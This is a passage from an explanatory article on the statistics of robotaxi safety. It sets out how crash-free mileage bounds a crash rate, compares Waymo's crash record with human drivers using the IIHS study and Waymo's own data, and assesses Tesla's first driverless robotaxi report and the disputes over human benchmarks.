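If a fleet averages r crashes per mile, the chance that it has none in n miles is e^(−r × n), which is 5% when r × n = 3.0. After n miles without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, because a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of having no crashes. For 100 crash-free rides of 5 miles each, the limit is 6,000 crashes per million miles, more than a thousand times the human rate.

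In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock applied this to traffic deaths. At the human rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 deaths would occur over that distance at the human rate.

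A fleet with half the human death rate would still probably fail the 275-million-mile test, because it has only a 22% chance (e^−1.5) of driving that far without a death. Decisions about a fleet's safety therefore have to rely mainly on more frequent events, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and on the assumption that a fleet with far fewer of these also has fewer deaths.

### A record made of many software versions

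All these calculations assume a constant rate, but each software release may drive differently. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every eight weeks, so each release covers 32 million miles. Even if a release causes no deaths, that distance is only enough to show that its death rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the human rate.

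Combining crash data from several software releases gives a tighter limit on the crash rate but can hide a faulty release. If a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and a faulty release then has 1.8 per million over the next 20 million, the combined rate rises only to 0.69, even though the new release's rate is three times the earlier one.

Waymo pools all its driverless miles. It argues that researchers commonly group several versions or even manufacturers to measure the effect of a safety technology, that most of its miles are recent, and that smaller groups give less certain results. It approves each new software release using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It uses the crash record only afterward, to check that process. A regulator who trusts the pooled record is therefore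 also trusting the approval process to catch a bad release, which it failed to do in August 2025.

A company with a fleet the size of Waymo's could publish an injury-crash rate for every software release. At the rate Waymo estimates for human drivers, there would be about 120 injury crashes in 32 million miles, so a large change in the rate would show within weeks.

### An outside count of Waymo's crashes

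Companies operating automated vehicles have had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed this difference in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They reduced 1,692 reports on automated vehicles, from July 2021 to December 2024, to 977 separate incidents. After they removed incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car under manual control, 736 with a usable description remained.

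The researchers then judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved a Waymo without a human driver. For comparison, they used police-reported crashes and official mileage from the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, where driverless Waymos didn't operate at the time.

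| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The Austin figure is very uncertain, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with any rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. San Francisco's smaller difference may come partly from the comparison area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

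Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. A car that kept braking for no reason would probably have been hit from behind more often.

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers chose to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The researchers left out 308, and Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if 139 of those had been wrongly discarded. That many errors is unlikely, because federal reports mention police involvement in only 16% of the discarded crashes, compared with 68% of the "yes" crashes and 42% of the "maybe" ones.

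### Waymo's own count

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets in five areas up to June 2026. It counts crashes by outcome, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
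| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the Institute's study, Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers. They estimated it was 19% higher, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. The larger sample settles the question, with nine Waymo crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

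The two studies also agree closely on injuries. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, even though their human rate was only 1.49 per million miles, less than half the human rate of 3.77 that Waymo uses. In the San Francisco area, their human rate is 1.27 and Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo raises the police figures by a factor of about 1.5 to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that the federal road-safety agency estimates go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes.

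The size of Waymo's lead over human drivers depends on the benchmark, but Waymo still has the lower rate when the comparison uses the figures least favourable to it. These are its own count of every alleged injury and the Institute's lower human rate, without any correction. On those figures, Waymo's rate is 55% lower (0.67 against 1.49).

### Too few deaths to compare

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the automated vehicles in their sample. In the same areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash.) At that rate, human drivers would be in an average of 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of being in none.

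Over 271 million miles, about six fatal crashes would be expected. Waymo doesn't list deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. Its rates correspond to about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, excluding any for which Waymo couldn't obtain the police report. One or no fatal crashes would be good evidence of a lower rate, but chance could easily explain the difference between three and six.

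### Tesla's first robotaxi report

Tesla published its first safety report on driverless robotaxis in October 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the cars drove 3.1 million miles between January 22 and October 18 with no employee on board. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 crashes with injuries, 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist.

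If no events occur, the 95% upper limit on the event rate, relative to the human rate, is 3.0 divided by the number of events expected at the human rate. For injuries the limit is 3.0 / 9.1, or 33% of the human rate, which would be an excellent result. For airbag deployments it is 73%. For events involving pedestrians and cyclists it is almost six times the human rate, so a count of zero is not evidence that the rate is below the human one.

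The injury result depends on whether Tesla counted crashes the same way for robotaxis and human drivers. Tesla's injury count of zero covers only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag describes a crash that Tesla left out, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. It isn't clear whether Tesla restricted the human figure in the same way. The table gives the limit under different assumptions, using Teoh and colleagues' rate of 1.42 police-reported injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in Austin.

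| Assumption | Injury crashes expected | Counted | 95% limit, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's own figures | 9.1 | 0 | 33% |
| The SUV crash counts too | 9.1 | 1 | 52% |
| Human rate from Austin police reports | 4.4 | 0 | 68% |
| The same, halved to leave out crashes where the other vehicle made first contact | 2.2 | 0 | 136% |

The last row is probably too harsh, since people don't report every injury crash. Even so, it shows that the evidence for Tesla is promising but not yet conclusive. There was even less evidence earlier in the year, when Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of also driving 380,000 miles without an incident.

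Only 113,000 of Tesla's miles were in rain. At the rate of injury crashes Tesla gives for average human drivers, a person would have a 72% chance of driving that far without one, so the report can't resolve the doubts about camera-only systems that arose from the crashes in glare, fog and dust.

Tesla's robotaxi crash records don't show how reliably the cars drive at 65 mph, because the fleet has driven few or no highway miles. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives a median speed of 1 mph just before the crash for all 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the federal file, none of them on a highway. The low median doesn't prove that the cars usually drive slowly, because other vehicles often hit stationary robotaxis. Waymos were stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes in the Institute's study.

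Tesla's total leaves out trips with a safety monitor on board. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without. The crashes without monitors happened over nearly 2 million miles, a rate of about 12 per million, which is three times the human rate in the Institute's study. That comparison is unfair to Tesla because the federal file also includes events that few people would report to the police. In one, a Cybercab drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking lot at up to 3 mph.

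Motorhead also found that a remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes, usually because the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote operator driving. Tesla counts crashes under remote control, so its record covers both the software and the remote drivers.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Fortune (2026), objects that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The Institute's later study partly answers this by comparing the same urban areas and types of road, but it doesn't match trips by hour, weather or vehicle, or compare Waymo with professional drivers. Waymo replies that there are no public data on crashes and miles driven for taxis or ride-hailing cars. Waymo's own comparison also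 doesn't adjust for time of day, and it doesn't cover any city with much snow.

Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If such drivers caused half of all human crashes but drove almost none of the miles, removing them would cut the human crash rate in the Institute's study from 4.06 to 2.03, and Waymo's 1.28 would still be 37% lower. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare robotaxis with either the average driver or a sober, attentive one. The first comparison is right for predicting how the crash total will change when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, while the second is better for deciding whether a machine is as competent as it should be.

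Human drivers also use older cars with fewer safety features. To account for this, a study led by the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. The age of human drivers' cars therefore explains very little of the difference, though Waymo took part in the study.

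Empty cars could explain more of the reduction in injuries, because an empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. In the Institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had no one on board, and 81% of the crashes involving these empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is as large as its reduction in injuries.

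Estimates of unreported crashes are uncertain for every company. In its report on supervised driving, Tesla cites the same federal estimates as Waymo and acknowledges that such limitations may make its average for human drivers too high or too low. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Confusing the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in crashes can double or halve a result. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the human figure must count vehicles too. For 2022, Waymo cites national figures of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles for human drivers.

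Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for advice, so their crash record shows how well the perception system works with help. Waymo argues that this help has always been part of the design, and a passenger has no reason to care who prevented a crash. But the record may get worse when many cars need help at once, as they did in San Francisco's power cut.

### A low crash rate with repeated failures

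Waymo argues that its crash rate is so low that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations people face. The argument is good for situations that are both common and dangerous, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week meets these situations constantly, so failures would soon cause injuries.

Injury rates don't show whether a fleet handles rare scenes reliably. If Waymo's cars mishandled one in five scenes of a kind that comes up once in a million miles, and one in ten of those failures injured someone, the company's current injury rate would rise by only 3%, which would be hard to notice.

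Crash records also don't reveal failures that seldom end in a crash. If Waymo's cars had illegally passed 10,000 school buses without hitting anyone, its injury rate would be the same. The closed-lane failures are also missing because they happened on freeways, and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Tesla's count, too, leaves out failures that don't end in a crash. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), federal regulators are examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools, in incidents without a collision or injury.

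A decision-maker therefore also needs failure rates per encounter, which the 3/n rule can bound. If a fleet passes 300 stopped school buses without a violation, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is 1 per 100 buses. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the fleet has to pass 30,000 buses without a violation. A large fleet may meet that many in regular service. For closed freeway lanes, most of the encounters would have to come from simulation or from cars with a safety driver. Companies rarely publish such figures. Regulators could require them to count every encounter, including those the car handled correctly, and could set the limit before seeing the results.

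### What the records show about lidar

Waymo uses lidar and has the best crash record, but comparing its fleet with Tesla's can't isolate the effect of lidar. The two also differ in their maps, software, cities, remote help and years of driverless experience.

The records aren't good enough to rank the two companies by safety. Tesla reported no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, a fleet would average about two over that distance and have a 12% chance of none, so Tesla's record is consistent with a fleet as safe as Waymo's. Because Tesla counts only crashes in which its car made the first contact, the record is also consistent with a much less safe fleet.

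Companies with lidar have had very different results. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, used cameras, lidar and radar, as Waymo does. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's driverless cars were, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of their reportable crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo's. Cruise didn't publish comparable mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate its crash rate.

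Measuring what lidar contributes takes a controlled experiment like the one described earlier for radar.
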